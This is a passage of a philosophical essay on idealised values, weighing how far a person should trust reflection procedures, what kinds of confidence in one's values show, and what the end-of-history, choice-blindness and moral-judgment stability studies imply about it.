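Sobel also considers the objection that the ice-cream test is only about means. The taster wanted a flavour she would enjoy all along, and she learned from the test which one it was, without changing what she wanted for its own sake. The philosopher Donald Hubin takes a similar approach, on which a person's actual intrinsic desires have authority and the facts determine what would satisfy them. Sobel answers that Enoch can't rely on this objection, because Enoch demands a reason for privileging intrinsic desires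 too. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but other critics could still press the objection. If they are right, the example supports correcting Alfred's belief about his robot puppy and little more.

Even a perfect forecast might not settle the donor's choice, and the ghost's travels might not either. Never existing involves no experience for her to forecast.

Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. He thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The role matters to the donor, who might use idealisation to clear up confusion about what she already values or to acquire values where she has none. A good reason for the first use need not be a reason for the second.

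### Choosing without reference to the person's attitudes

Carlsmith asks where a procedure could get its authority. One possibility is that some procedure is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, and he finds full information the most promising candidate. Full information would prevent mistakes about means, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin. But only Alfred's case, of the eight he discusses, is straightforwardly a mistake of this kind. Most of the others involve conflicts between things the person wants or believes, which idealisation is also supposed to resolve.

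Another argument for full information is that, if there are no independent facts about value, a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world and so no reason to delay a decision. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this argument, but he asks about people who have little interest in the truth, such as someone who would, given the opportunity, deliberately stop inquiring and lock in a comforting falsehood. It isn't clear why this person's idealised self should have to learn all the facts before deciding whether to deceive himself. One possible answer is Williams's claim that every rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. But Sobel rejects that justification, and the self-deceiver at least seems to lack this interest.

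Carlsmith's doubts about the galaxy-brained being that developed from Fido apply here too. Even if a procedure can produce a well-informed mind, that alone doesn't give the new mind authority over the original one.

A deeper difficulty comes from the view, associated with David Hume and accepted by many subjectivists, that facts can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If incomplete knowledge of the world can't resolve a conflict between two things the donor values for their own sake, complete knowledge can't either. Even if she knew everything about both charities and their effects, she would still have to resolve the conflict herself.

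She might look for reflective equilibrium by adjusting her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But she has to decide how much weight to give each. For example, a principle of maximising total wellbeing is simple, but it conflicts with her belief that nobody loses anything by never existing. Scientists can justify preferring simple theories if simple theories turn out to be true more often. Carlsmith considers borrowing the standards that work in science and mathematics, where people can check the results, but he sees no obvious reason why they should apply where there is no independent truth to get right.

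Other choices about the procedure raise the same problem. A parliament of copies needs voting rules, and calling for "the best" rules doesn't explain what makes them best. Philosophers often ask the idealised person to reflect in a "cool hour", but the facts don't show that calm is better than passion. They also don't show that she should have more empathy, or which of her tendencies count as biases. These requirements may all be sensible, but they are value judgements, so someone who builds them into the procedure can't present its result as what the facts alone support.

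### Choosing by the person's present attitudes

A natural approach is to let the donor make these judgements herself. She can choose to reflect calmly because she trusts herself more when calm, and to include empathy because she wants to be empathetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" works partly this way, since it refers to what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were.

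But the donor may disagree with herself about procedures as much as she does about population ethics. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting rule. Telling its members to use the best rule to choose one wouldn't help them. Carlsmith also doubts the assumption, which some people make, that everyone is already following an implicit plan for working out their values and only has to run it to its end. He imagines Bob, whose choice of moral parliament depends on the weather or on what he had for breakfast. There is a fact about what Bob would do in each situation, but describing all these choices as steps in one plan takes a lot of interpretation.

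Even if the donor's preferences about procedures were clear, we would still need a reason for them to outrank her other attitudes. Harriet wants to be rid of her sadistic desire, but the fact that this want is about another desire doesn't show that it should take priority. Similarly, a person may value consistency and also value the things she would have to give up to become consistent. Carlsmith thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency than this suggests, but he doesn't try to say it in the essay.

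If present preferences fix the correct procedure, then nobody can be wrong about which procedure is correct for them. This is hard to accept, because people do question their methods. Suppose the donor endorses a certain way of reflecting, then learns that it would make her stop caring whether anyone goes blind. She could let the concern go, or she could decide that something must be wrong with the method. The second response makes sense even if she has predicted the method's result perfectly, but only if her concern for people can count against her preference about how to reflect.

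We think other people can make such mistakes too. Carlsmith's example is someone who is happy to look at whirling pixels that will reprogram them. Saying that this person would not choose the pixels if they were wiser already appeals to their idealised attitudes.

### Choosing by idealised attitudes

Suppose, then, that the right procedure for the donor is the one she would choose if she were idealised. To find out what she would choose, we have to know which procedure to use to idealise her. If we should use the right one, we still have to know which one that is, which was the original question.

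Some procedures avoid the circle by being self-ratifying, which means that a person who went through the procedure would endorse it. But this test is much too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed the donor into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful, because she would think the brainwashing had shown her what mattered. Conservative procedures can pass just as easily, since a man whose procedure forbids him to question his religion may well come out convinced that the rule was wise. Failing the test might still count against a procedure, because it is a bad sign if a person would regret the process that formed her values.

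The donor could compromise by starting with a procedure she likes now and adding a way to check it, but Carlsmith explains why this leads to a regress. Ten copies of her might think for a thousand years, taking a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. The second group could make mistakes too, so she might want a third group to check it, and a fourth to check the third. She could also ask why there should be ten copies instead of a hundred, or why they should stop after a thousand years. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number, where any answer can be beaten. He pictures an endless army of copies of himself, none of whom can move until a supervisor arrives to approve the step.

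Checks on a watch could also go on for ever. Its owner could compare it with a second watch, then compare the second with a more accurate clock. She stops when greater accuracy is no longer worth the trouble, and stopping doesn't affect what time it is. Under idealising subjectivism, the stopping point can affect what is valuable relative to a person, because the result of the chosen procedure is supposed to constitute the truth about that. Suppose the donor's copies would favour one charity after ten rounds of checking and the other after eleven. If the official procedure has ten rounds, the choice of that number decides what is valuable relative to the donor. The regress would be harmless if further rounds stopped changing the answer, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they would.

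Carlsmith separates this problem from more practical ones, such as how to reflect with limited time, or how to find a process that one would be happy to trust over one's present opinion. Those problems might be solvable even if no final procedure settles what is truly valuable relative to a person.

### How much idealisation these reasons support

The case for correcting mistakes about means is strong on almost any theory. Sobel's argument also supports giving people an accurate and vivid understanding of their options, as long as they still judge those options by their own motivations. The appeal to present attitudes can support much more extensive idealisation, but only for people who want it. A donor who longed to become vastly wiser would have a reason for it that a more cautious donor would lack. None of these arguments shows that one extensive procedure is correct for everyone, or even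 for a single person with conflicting wishes.

Extensive idealisation is more exposed to the problem because it requires more choices. Someone has to decide which abilities to add, how the copies should vote, and how many rounds of checking are enough. A modest procedure avoids most of these choices, but it still has to stop somewhere, and the donor cannot prove that ten years is the right length any more than they could for a thousand.

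Protecting some of the donor's values also needs a justification. The philosopher Robert Noggle gives priority to the desires with which a person identifies more strongly, and convictions are plausibly among them. Sobel quotes Enoch's response that such a restriction is not exactly idealisation but needs a reason in the same way. The donor may say that she protects her concern for others because she is committed to it. That explains her choice but doesn't justify it, since the slaveholder could say the same about his belief. The fact that every alternative to present values is hard to justify is also not enough reason to protect them.

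The lack of a final justification therefore counts against any procedure, conservative or extensive, whose result is supposed to determine what is valuable. It matters much less if the donor defers to a procedure as a practical policy, because she then needs only more reason to trust the procedure than her present leaning. Modest idealisation has an advantage here, since she can follow more of its reasoning. But it also requires her to choose which values to protect, and Carlsmith thinks such choices partly create a person's values instead of discovering them.

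## What confidence in one's values shows

A donor who reflects conservatively has to choose which values to protect, and she would naturally choose the ones she is surest of. Gloor's side of the 2021 exchange assumes something similar, since he thinks people with firm convictions have the most to lose by deferring. But being sure can mean several things. If the donor says she is sure she should help others, she may be predicting that she won't change her mind. She may mean that helping matters a great deal to her and that she would hate to stop caring about it. She may think she understands the alternatives well enough to reject them. Or she may just believe the view is correct.

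### Four kinds of confidence

These four usually go together, but a person can have some without the others. For example, a devoted altruist might know what Carlsmith's egoist novel does to its readers and belong to a book club that has chosen it for next month. She thinks she will probably become an egoist, and this horrifies her because she is as attached to altruism as ever. She knows the philosophical defences of egoism well enough to teach a class on them. She also believes that altruism is right and that the novel's readers have gone wrong. If a friend asked how confident she was in her values, she could truthfully answer "very" or "hardly at all", depending on whether the friend meant that her values are right or that she will keep them.

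She predicts that she will become an egoist if she goes to the book club and stay an altruist if she misses it. Any prediction about one's values needs a condition of this sort, such as ten more years of ordinary life or ten years of reading philosophy. Her attachment is a fact about her now, so it doesn't need one.

A conviction in Gloor's sense is a view that a person both expects to keep and guards. In the comments on *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, a reader asked how anyone could safely form convictions when a persuasive argument might turn up tomorrow. The only way the reader could think of was to never let certain arguments or ideas change one's mind, which seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that he meant something much weaker, and that people with convictions will still occasionally change their minds. If they do so often, their predictions are badly calibrated,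 meaning that they keep their convictions less often than their confidence implied.

On this definition, the altruist no longer quite has a conviction once she hears about the book club, though she wants unusually strongly to protect her values. Gloor thinks people like her have good reason to form convictions early if they distrust their ability to resist unwanted changes during reflection and hold views that feel too important to put at risk. So a person may want to protect a value either because she expects it to survive reflection or because she fears that it won't.

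If the altruist is an idealising subjectivist, her belief that altruism is correct is also a prediction, though about her idealised self rather than about next month. An idealised self with full information has presumably read the novel, so the altruist must either accept that egoism may be right relative to her or explain why the novel shouldn't count.

Someone can also be firmly committed to a view without thinking it is the only correct one. Gloor compares moral outlooks to kinds of athletic fitness. A runner can devote herself to marathons while knowing that other athletes want a sprinter's body, and neither is mistaken about fitness. He thinks anti-realists can hold moral views in the same way. An anti-realist may expect to keep her view, care deeply about it and understand the alternatives, and still regard some of them as equally defensible.

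### Stating a rival's case

Gloor thinks someone has a solid grasp of the alternatives if, for example, they would probably pass an "ideological Turing test" set by prominent thinkers who see the matter differently. In this test, a person tries to pass as someone who holds a view they reject, much as a machine in Alan Turing's original test tries to pass as a human in conversation.

The donor could write a short defence of the view that it is good to create happy people, and mix it with defences by people who hold that view. She would pass if other supporters couldn't tell which was hers. She might fail by writing that people who never exist have been treated unfairly, because many supporters don't think this. They think a happy life adds something good to the world, whether or not its absence would wrong anyone. If she had rejected their view because nobody can be unfair to the non-existent,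 she would have rejected a claim they didn't make.

Gloor thinks that to form convictions early, people need to understand the options well enough to conclude that they are unlikely to meet an argument that shakes their view, or a better way of framing the whole debate. Passing the test would also give the donor some support for that conclusion, since fewer surprises are left if she has already faced the other side's best arguments in their best form. But Gloor speaks only of being likely to pass, and people may overrate their grasp of views they dislike, so she would learn more by taking the test.

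However, a donor can only be tested on views that somebody already holds. Gloor pictures the moral options as a landscape partly hidden by fog, and says some fog always remains. What look like several separate hills could be the edge of one huge mountain further off. The donor might be able to pass for a supporter of every existing theory of population ethics and still lack the concept that a better theory would use.

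A person can also state a view well without feeling its appeal. The altruist could pass for an egoist before reading the novel, and the novel might still convert her by making egoism vivid. Passing also doesn't show that one's own view is right, since two donors on opposite sides could each pass the other's test. Gloor suspects that how readily people settle on a view depends partly on their intellectual history and cognitive style, including how much they dislike leaving questions open. Two people who understand the arguments equally well may therefore differ in confidence because of temperament.

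### How well people predict their own values

Most people predict their future values without taking any such test, and some evidence suggests that they expect too little change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 people, 82% of them women, through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Everyone rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Participants were then randomly assigned to give either the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or the ratings they expected to give ten years later.

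The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared the change that 30-year-olds expected over the next decade with the change that 40-year-olds remembered from the last one. On average, the younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50. It was also larger for values (−0.46) than for personality (−0.14) or for preferences such as favourite foods (−0.19). These figures are standardised regression coefficients, which measure the size of the gap relative to the variation between people.

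The comparison relies on the older group's memories. Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objected that the finding would be easier to believe with data on how much people had actually changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had some such data for personality, from a separate American survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement between the two tests, where 1 would mean no change, these adults scored 0.52. The French participants' memories implied almost the same figure, 0.51, while their predictions implied 0.65. So people seem to have remembered fairly accurately how much their personalities had changed, but predicted too little change. The researchers made no such check for values, and some of the gap between remembered and predicted change in values may come from 40-year-olds who exaggerate how different they used to be.

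Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that a person can expect to change and still be right to predict no particular change. Suppose each of someone's five favourite things has a 30% chance of being different in ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Berreby applies the objection to the study of preferences, but it also affects the study of values. Someone who expects her rating of security to move by two points, but has no idea in which direction, can do no better than predict her present rating, even though she will truthfully report a two-point change ten years later.

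The researchers' other results partly answer this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years and how much they would change over the next ten, and found the same kind of gap, although the question did not mention values. In the study of preferences, participants had originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". When the researchers used the full scale, which let people express doubt, the coefficient shrank from −0.19 to −0.06 but remained statistically significant. This suggests Ellenberg's point explains much of the gap in preferences, but perhaps not all of it.

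So the donor has a reason to be less confident that she will keep her present values, though it is hard to say how much less. One of the two possible explanations Quoidbach and colleagues offer for the illusion is that people find it difficult to imagine how they will change, and may take this difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. If the donor is sure she will never see anything good in creating happy people because she can't imagine seeing it, she may be making this mistake. Preparing for an ideological Turing test would help her correct it.

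The study counted any movement in people's ratings as change, whether or not it was for the better. The essay *Value uncertainty* distinguishes what a person will value in future from what they would value if they were better informed, and from what they would value after idealisation. Someone's values may change because they believe misinformation about immigrants, copy attractive or high-status people, or have different hormone levels than before. A young donor might correctly predict that she will care less about strangers once she has a mortgage and three children, but that would tell her little about whether a wiser version of her would.

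### Defending answers one never gave

Someone may also feel sure of a view because she can easily give reasons for it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick borrowed from stage magic to test how much this ability shows about a person's views. In their study, 160 people walking through a park in Sweden filled in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated twelve moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email.

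Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came away, leaving the ratings in place but uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. A person who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked everyone to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

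Participants failed to notice just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many then defended the new answer. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion.

The researchers had also asked people how strong their moral opinions were in general. Those who said their opinions were strong were no better at noticing the reversals. People were more likely to notice when their answer to a statement had been extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals at the very ends of the scale. As Hall and colleagues point out, extreme answers also moved further. Reversing a 9 turned it into a 1, while reversing a 6 turned it into a 4. People may have noticed these reversals because the change was so large, rather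 than because they held extreme views more firmly.

This result is easy to overinterpret. Somebody who sees an answer marked on her own form may reasonably trust the form over her memory, especially if she has never heard of surveys that change people's answers. The study didn't test whether anyone still held the reversed opinion a week later. People were asked how strong their moral opinions were in general, so we can't tell whether someone who was particularly sure about surveillance would have noticed that her answer on it had changed. Involvement with an issue does seem to help, since politically active people who were asked about current issues noticed more reversals than those who were asked about general principles.

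Still, this survey isn't the only evidence for the effect. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* describes similar results with faces, consumer products and political preferences, and reports that many people miss the switch even when researchers take attention and engagement into account. In an earlier jam and tea experiment by Hall and colleagues, people who missed a switch were as confident as usual in a choice they hadn't made.

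The result counts against taking fluent arguments as a sign of a settled view. It would not much surprise Gloor, who suspects that when people credit their view of population ethics to a complicated argument, the view often rests on a strong intuition about a simple thought experiment, and the theory is added afterwards. Hall and colleagues see a difficulty for explanations of this kind. If strong gut feelings had produced the original answers, the reversed ones should have felt wrong, and often they apparently didn't. Perhaps people's intuitions about these statements were weaker than their ratings suggested. If so, the donor should ask whether her own leaning comes from an intuition strong enough to make the opposite view feel wrong, even if someone told her she had chosen it.

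### The same question a week later

She could also ask herself the same question again once she has had time to forget her answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, did this with 288 people, nearly all of them British, using six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. They answered again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed to make the stories seem less familiar.

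The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Helzer and colleagues found the same figure in a similar 2017 study. Some of the differences were small, but on average 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other on a given dilemma. These reversals averaged about three and a half points, so they were not just small shifts around the midpoint. Over the six dilemmas, 54% of participants reversed at least one judgement within about a week.

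Changing one's mind after further thought is not a defect, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to see whether the new judgements lasted. Judgements changed for good reasons should mostly have lasted, but the odds of reversing a judgement between the second and third rounds were about five times higher for people who had already reversed it between the first and second. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict who would change.

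Answers to dilemmas about killing do not seem to be unusually unstable, even if the dilemmas are unusually hard. The correlations were in the same range as those for other moral questionnaires. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas directly with two such questionnaires and found that the answers were about equally stable. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found that the wording or format of a question could also affect which of two acts people judged to be more moral.

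Measurement error could account for some of the instability. A person paid a dollar to rate six imaginary deaths may not think as carefully as she would about a real one, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that real moral judgements may be steadier. They did not measure confidence directly, but they did consider whether people had become more confident by the second round. If so, ratings should have become more extreme, but they showed no tendency to do so.

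### Which kind of confidence predicts stability

Unstable survey answers need not mean that someone's commitments are unstable. The donor's concern for others has probably shaped her career, her friendships and what she does with her money, and she has kept it through many changes of mood. None of these experiments tracked a commitment like that. Her leaning in population ethics is more like the judgements they did study, because it is an opinion about unusual cases that she seldom has to act on. If it rests on her response to one thought experiment, the retest results are a good reason not to trust that response.

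Of the four kinds of confidence, only the prediction is directly about whether she will change, so it is the one to use as a guide to stability, though it is a poor guide until tested. She can improve it by looking at how often she has changed her mind on similar questions, and by answering the same question several times over a few months without looking at her earlier answers. She can also learn the rival view well enough to pass for one of its supporters, then see whether her own answer survives. If it does, she has some evidence that her view will last. These checks mostly concern ordinary life and reading, and they are much weaker evidence of what she would value after decades in a simulated world or with a larger mind.

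The altruist's attachment to a value mainly shows how much she would mind losing it. In Hall and colleagues' survey, people who thought of themselves as having strong moral opinions did not notice reversals more often than others did. Attachment can make a value last longer, since she may stay away from the book club. But her altruism then survives because she has avoided the novel, so its survival does not show what would happen if she read it.

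People can believe a view is correct and still give it up later, as the altruist expects to do. A view can also last without being correct. For example, a slaveholder who never doubted his right to own people could have accurately predicted that he would still believe in it fifty years later.

The donor is fairly confident that she will go on caring about other people, and she would mind very much if she stopped. She can't say the same about her view that nobody loses anything by never existing. She has held it for a while and can defend it fluently, but she wouldn't much mind giving it up if someone showed her a better one.

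## How confidence changes the case for idealising

The donor is deeply attached to helping others but only leans towards a view in population ethics. Gloor's 2021 comment implies that she should treat the two differently. He wrote that the importance of moral reflection for a person is "exactly proportional to their credence in it changing their thinking" (a credence is the probability someone gives to a claim). On his account, very uncertain people have almost nothing to lose by reflecting, and people risk losing more as they become more certain.

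### What a convinced person can lose

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* explains this loss by picturing a foggy landscape in which each mountain is a complete moral view. Someone who sees several mountains may feel that choosing any one would be arbitrary. Gloor thinks she has nothing to lose by looking further, since she might discover that there is only one mountain after all. Another person may see the same mountains and already have found hers. She would have to give it up to go back to open-minded reflection. Gloor calls this "an actual loss" if she was right about what she saw.

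A moral realist might reply that losing a conviction is trivial compared with missing the moral truth. Gloor argues that the two are equally bad. He says people who want to act morally care about concrete things, such as saving a drowning child, and would care just as much if other thoughtful people did not. He thinks the only moral truth worth discussing would consist in all careful thinkers finding the same considerations compelling. This won't satisfy a realist who believes that moral facts would hold even if they moved nobody, but it lets an anti-realist weigh gains and losses on the same scale.

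Gloor's argument relies on two kinds of confidence: expecting one's values not to change, and being attached to them. He means the first when he ties the importance of reflection to the chance of changing one's mind. But a failed prediction isn't a loss in itself. Gloor wouldn't mind, for example, if he someday came to like beetroot. A change of values is a loss because the person is attached to what she would give up.

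The altruist whose book club has chosen the egoist novel is confident in only one of these ways. She expects the novel to change her mind, so if the importance of reading it depends on how likely that is, reading it should be very important for her. But she would hate to become an egoist. Before she decides whether to read it, she needs to know whether the change would be an improvement, and she can't learn this from her expectation that she will change or from her attachment to altruism.

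### A simple model

A formula helps to separate these considerations. It is not Gloor's, and all the numbers used with it here are invented. Suppose that a person is considering some reflection procedure:

- *p* is the chance that it changes her mind.
- *q* is the chance that such a change is an insight, meaning a change she would welcome now if she understood how it came about.
- *G* is what she gains from an insight.
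- *L* is what she loses from an unwanted change.
- *c* is the cost of the procedure in time, money and effort.

If she measures gains, losses and costs in the same units and judges them by her present values, the expected value of the procedure is

*p*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*] − *c*.

The table gives the result for four cases before subtracting the cost.

| Person and procedure | *p* | *q* | *G* | *L* | Value before cost |
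|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, procedure she trusts | 0.6 | 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 3.84 |
| Convinced, extensive procedure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | −0.5 |
| Convinced, conservative procedure | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Undecided, procedure she distrusts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | −2.4 |

The undecided person who trusts her procedure is like the donor who takes population ethics to her library. She will probably change her mind (0.6), and the change will probably be an insight (0.7). An insight would gain her 10, while a change that isn't one would lose her only 2, because she was never strongly attached to her present view. Her expected gain is 0.6 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2) = 3.84.

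Suppose a convinced altruist is considering Gloor's full environment, with its simulated lives and altered copies of herself. She thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of changing her mind, but she can't tell whether a change would be an insight or a corruption, and a corruption would do more harm than an insight would do good. By her present values, she should decline. She can expect a slight gain from a conservative procedure that only corrects her factual errors and exposes contradictions, but it might not be worth a few weeks of her time.

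The undecided person with a distrusted procedure has the worst result of the four, although she has no conviction on the question she is considering. She may be unsure which of two views to accept and still be sure that many others would be terrible. For example, the donor hesitates between views that both require her to care about people. If a procedure left her caring only about paperclips, she would have lost something on either view. This supports Carlsmith's suggestion that very uncertain people might also have reason to be conservative.

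The formula also shows a limit to Gloor's claim about proportion. If the other quantities stay the same, doubling the chance of a change doubles the value of a good procedure, but it also doubles the harm of a bad one. Before costs, a procedure is worth using only if *q* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), a condition that doesn't include *p*. The convinced altruist would need at least a 60% chance that a change was an insight before she used the extensive procedure, while the donor in her library would need only about 17%. Someone who is almost certain that she won't change her mind has little to gain or lose from reflecting, so she has a reason not to spend much time on it, but her prediction doesn't give her a reason to shield her values.

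Attachment does give her such a reason, because it raises *L* and so raises the standard that a procedure has to meet. Believing that her present view is correct instead lowers her estimate of *q*, since she will regard most departures from the view as mistakes. This is reasonable if she has good grounds for the belief, but otherwise she will distrust the procedures that could correct her. A slaveholder would have seen almost no chance that becoming an abolitionist would be an insight, and would have thought the loss enormous. With those estimates, the formula would have given him reason to avoid any procedure that might change his mind. The formula therefore shows people what follows from their present values and estimates, and is no more reliable than those are.

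### What moral information is worth

Decision theorists have a standard method for calculating how much someone should pay for information before making a choice. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply it to moral information, which they define as anything that should change a person's degree of belief in some fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience.

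In their main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation would provide an extra year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. She could instead fund a campaign that would cause farms to raise 3,800 hens outside cages for every $100. She is 99% sure that this has no moral value. She gives the remaining 1% to the view that each hen raised this way is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, the campaign is worth 3.8 million human years. Multiplied by her 1% confidence, that is 38,000 years, fewer than the malaria charity would provide, so on her present beliefs she should give the money to the malaria charity.

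Now suppose that she could find out for certain which view is right. There is a 99% chance that the answer wouldn't change her grant, and so would be worth nothing to her. There is a 1% chance that she would switch to the hens and do an extra 3.7 million years' worth of good. The expected gain is 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer, on top of the grant, even though she is almost certain that it won't change her mind. In the simple model, a huge *G* makes up for a tiny *p*.

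Moral philosophy does not offer certainty, so MacAskill and his co-authors also calculate the value of less reliable information. If the leader thinks the balance of philosophical arguments favours the correct view 90% of the time, studying them is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75% reliability, this falls to about $299,000. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because she would fund the malaria charity whichever view the arguments favoured.

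Another of their examples concerns Sophie, who could become a lawyer and support her family or work for a charity that saves lives abroad. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. On these figures, she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics if this would settle the question. That is an upper limit, and a few years of study might teach her most of what she needs. But the calculation leaves out how she would feel about changing. If Sophie loves her family, she may very much mind coming to regard its twenty-two members as no more important than strangers.

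MacAskill and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the value of further study by asking how likely one is to change one's view for good reasons, and how much better one's decision would then be. This corresponds to the gain in the simple model, *pqG*, without the loss. In their examples, the value of information is also never negative, before subtracting what it takes to obtain it. For example, when the arguments are only 70% reliable, the foundation leader can ignore them and make the grant she would have made anyway.

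She can do this because the calculation assumes a perfectly rational person who acts on her own best judgement. Such a person gives each argument the weight it deserves and keeps the rest of her values as they were. But after reading the egoist novel, the altruist can't dismiss it as unreliable and carry on as before, because she is now an egoist and sees nothing wrong with it.

This narrows Gloor's point about what convinced people can lose. If a person can weigh new information properly, being sure of her values gives her no reason to avoid it, apart from the time and money it takes. The danger comes from procedures that change her without letting her weigh what they offer, and from her tendency to weigh things badly.

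### Why judge by present values?

So far, the person's present values have determined what counts as a gain or a loss. But she will live with the result later, when she may judge it differently. The altruist who becomes an egoist will probably be glad that she went to the book club. It isn't obvious why only her present horror at that change should count.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem about what she calls transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, these teach a person what something is like, which nothing else could teach her, and also change her core preferences or the way she lives. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) explains why this is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, on which people should choose the option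 with the highest expected value. If someone can't know what an experience is like, and it will change what she values, she seems unable to estimate its value beforehand.

Reflection can involve experiences of this kind. In a comment on his essay, Gloor suggests that helping someone through hardship, and finding it deeply fulfilling, could lead a person to develop an altruistic identity. That person could hardly estimate *G* and *L* in advance. The donor would have the same difficulty with living a simulated life as someone else, though the arguments about population ethics may be easier to assess beforehand.

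Some philosophers think people can rely on testimony about experiences they haven't had. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives a positive experience to everyone who looks inside, although nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that people should assign the values themselves in personally important decisions, and that relying on other people's ratings would make the choice less authentic.

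People's testimony about an experience is also weaker evidence when the experience changes the standards they judge it by, as reading the egoist novel does. A reader's approval is more informative if she can explain what she learned to someone who still holds the values she had before reading it.

It would be easier to trust a later self if values were beliefs about independent moral facts. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses a rule for this case, Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. It requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If ten years of study were equally likely to leave the donor 90% or 30% confident that it is good to create happy people, she should be 60% confident now.

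But Pettigrew finds this principle too restrictive. He describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. Fernando wants to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If his values are beliefs about what is good, the principle implies that he is irrational unless he already prefers to give it to his children. But someone who foresees a change in her values may think the change will be a mistake. The altruist thinks this about the change the novel would cause, so she can expect to become an egoist without becoming more inclined to believe egoism now.

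Pettigrew's own approach does not assume that there are independent facts about value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he recommends that a person facing such a choice treat herself as a collective of selves with different values. Under the method in his book, each past, present and future self rates the possible outcomes, the person gives each self a weight, and she chooses the option with the highest expected weighted average of these ratings.

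The choice of weights can change which life scores higher. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone in an oppressive society can work to reduce the oppression or adapt until she values the society as it is. Suppose her past and present selves would each give the life of adaptation 4 out of 10, while her future, adapted self would give it 9. All three selves would give the life of activism 5. With equal weights, adaptation scores about 5.7 and activism 5. If her future self has a tenth of the weight and the others share the rest, adaptation scores 4.5 and activism still scores 5.

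Pettigrew considers it intolerable to prefer adaptation in such a case. If present and future selves get equal weight, the same calculation could come out in favour of the bliss machine, or any procedure that left people sufficiently pleased with their new values. He thinks people may reasonably give more weight to their present selves, and to other selves whose relevant values are close to their present ones. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this, and he finds few firm constraints on how people set the weights.

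He draws on a case from Derek Parfit. Pyotr, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates, signs a document giving the land to the peasants when his father dies. He expects to lose his ideals, so he arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. He later loses his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. People can usually release others from promises made to them. To explain why the older Pyotr can't release Anna, Parfit suggests that he is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one who received her promise.

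Giving more weight to selves with similar values favours conservative idealisation, since a self whose values had changed greatly through reflection would have little influence. But it also protects bad values. A slaveholder would give very little weight to the abolitionist he might become. Pettigrew says people might give no weight to a self with impermissible values, but they would have to decide which values are impermissible, and a slaveholder might well decide that the abolitionist's are.

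According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. She also doubts that we can compare different selves' ratings. In the example, it isn't clear that the adapted self's 9 expresses a stronger preference than the activist's 5, since each self may use the scale differently. In *Choosing the self we want to be*, Paul advises people to keep in mind both who they are now and who they want to become.

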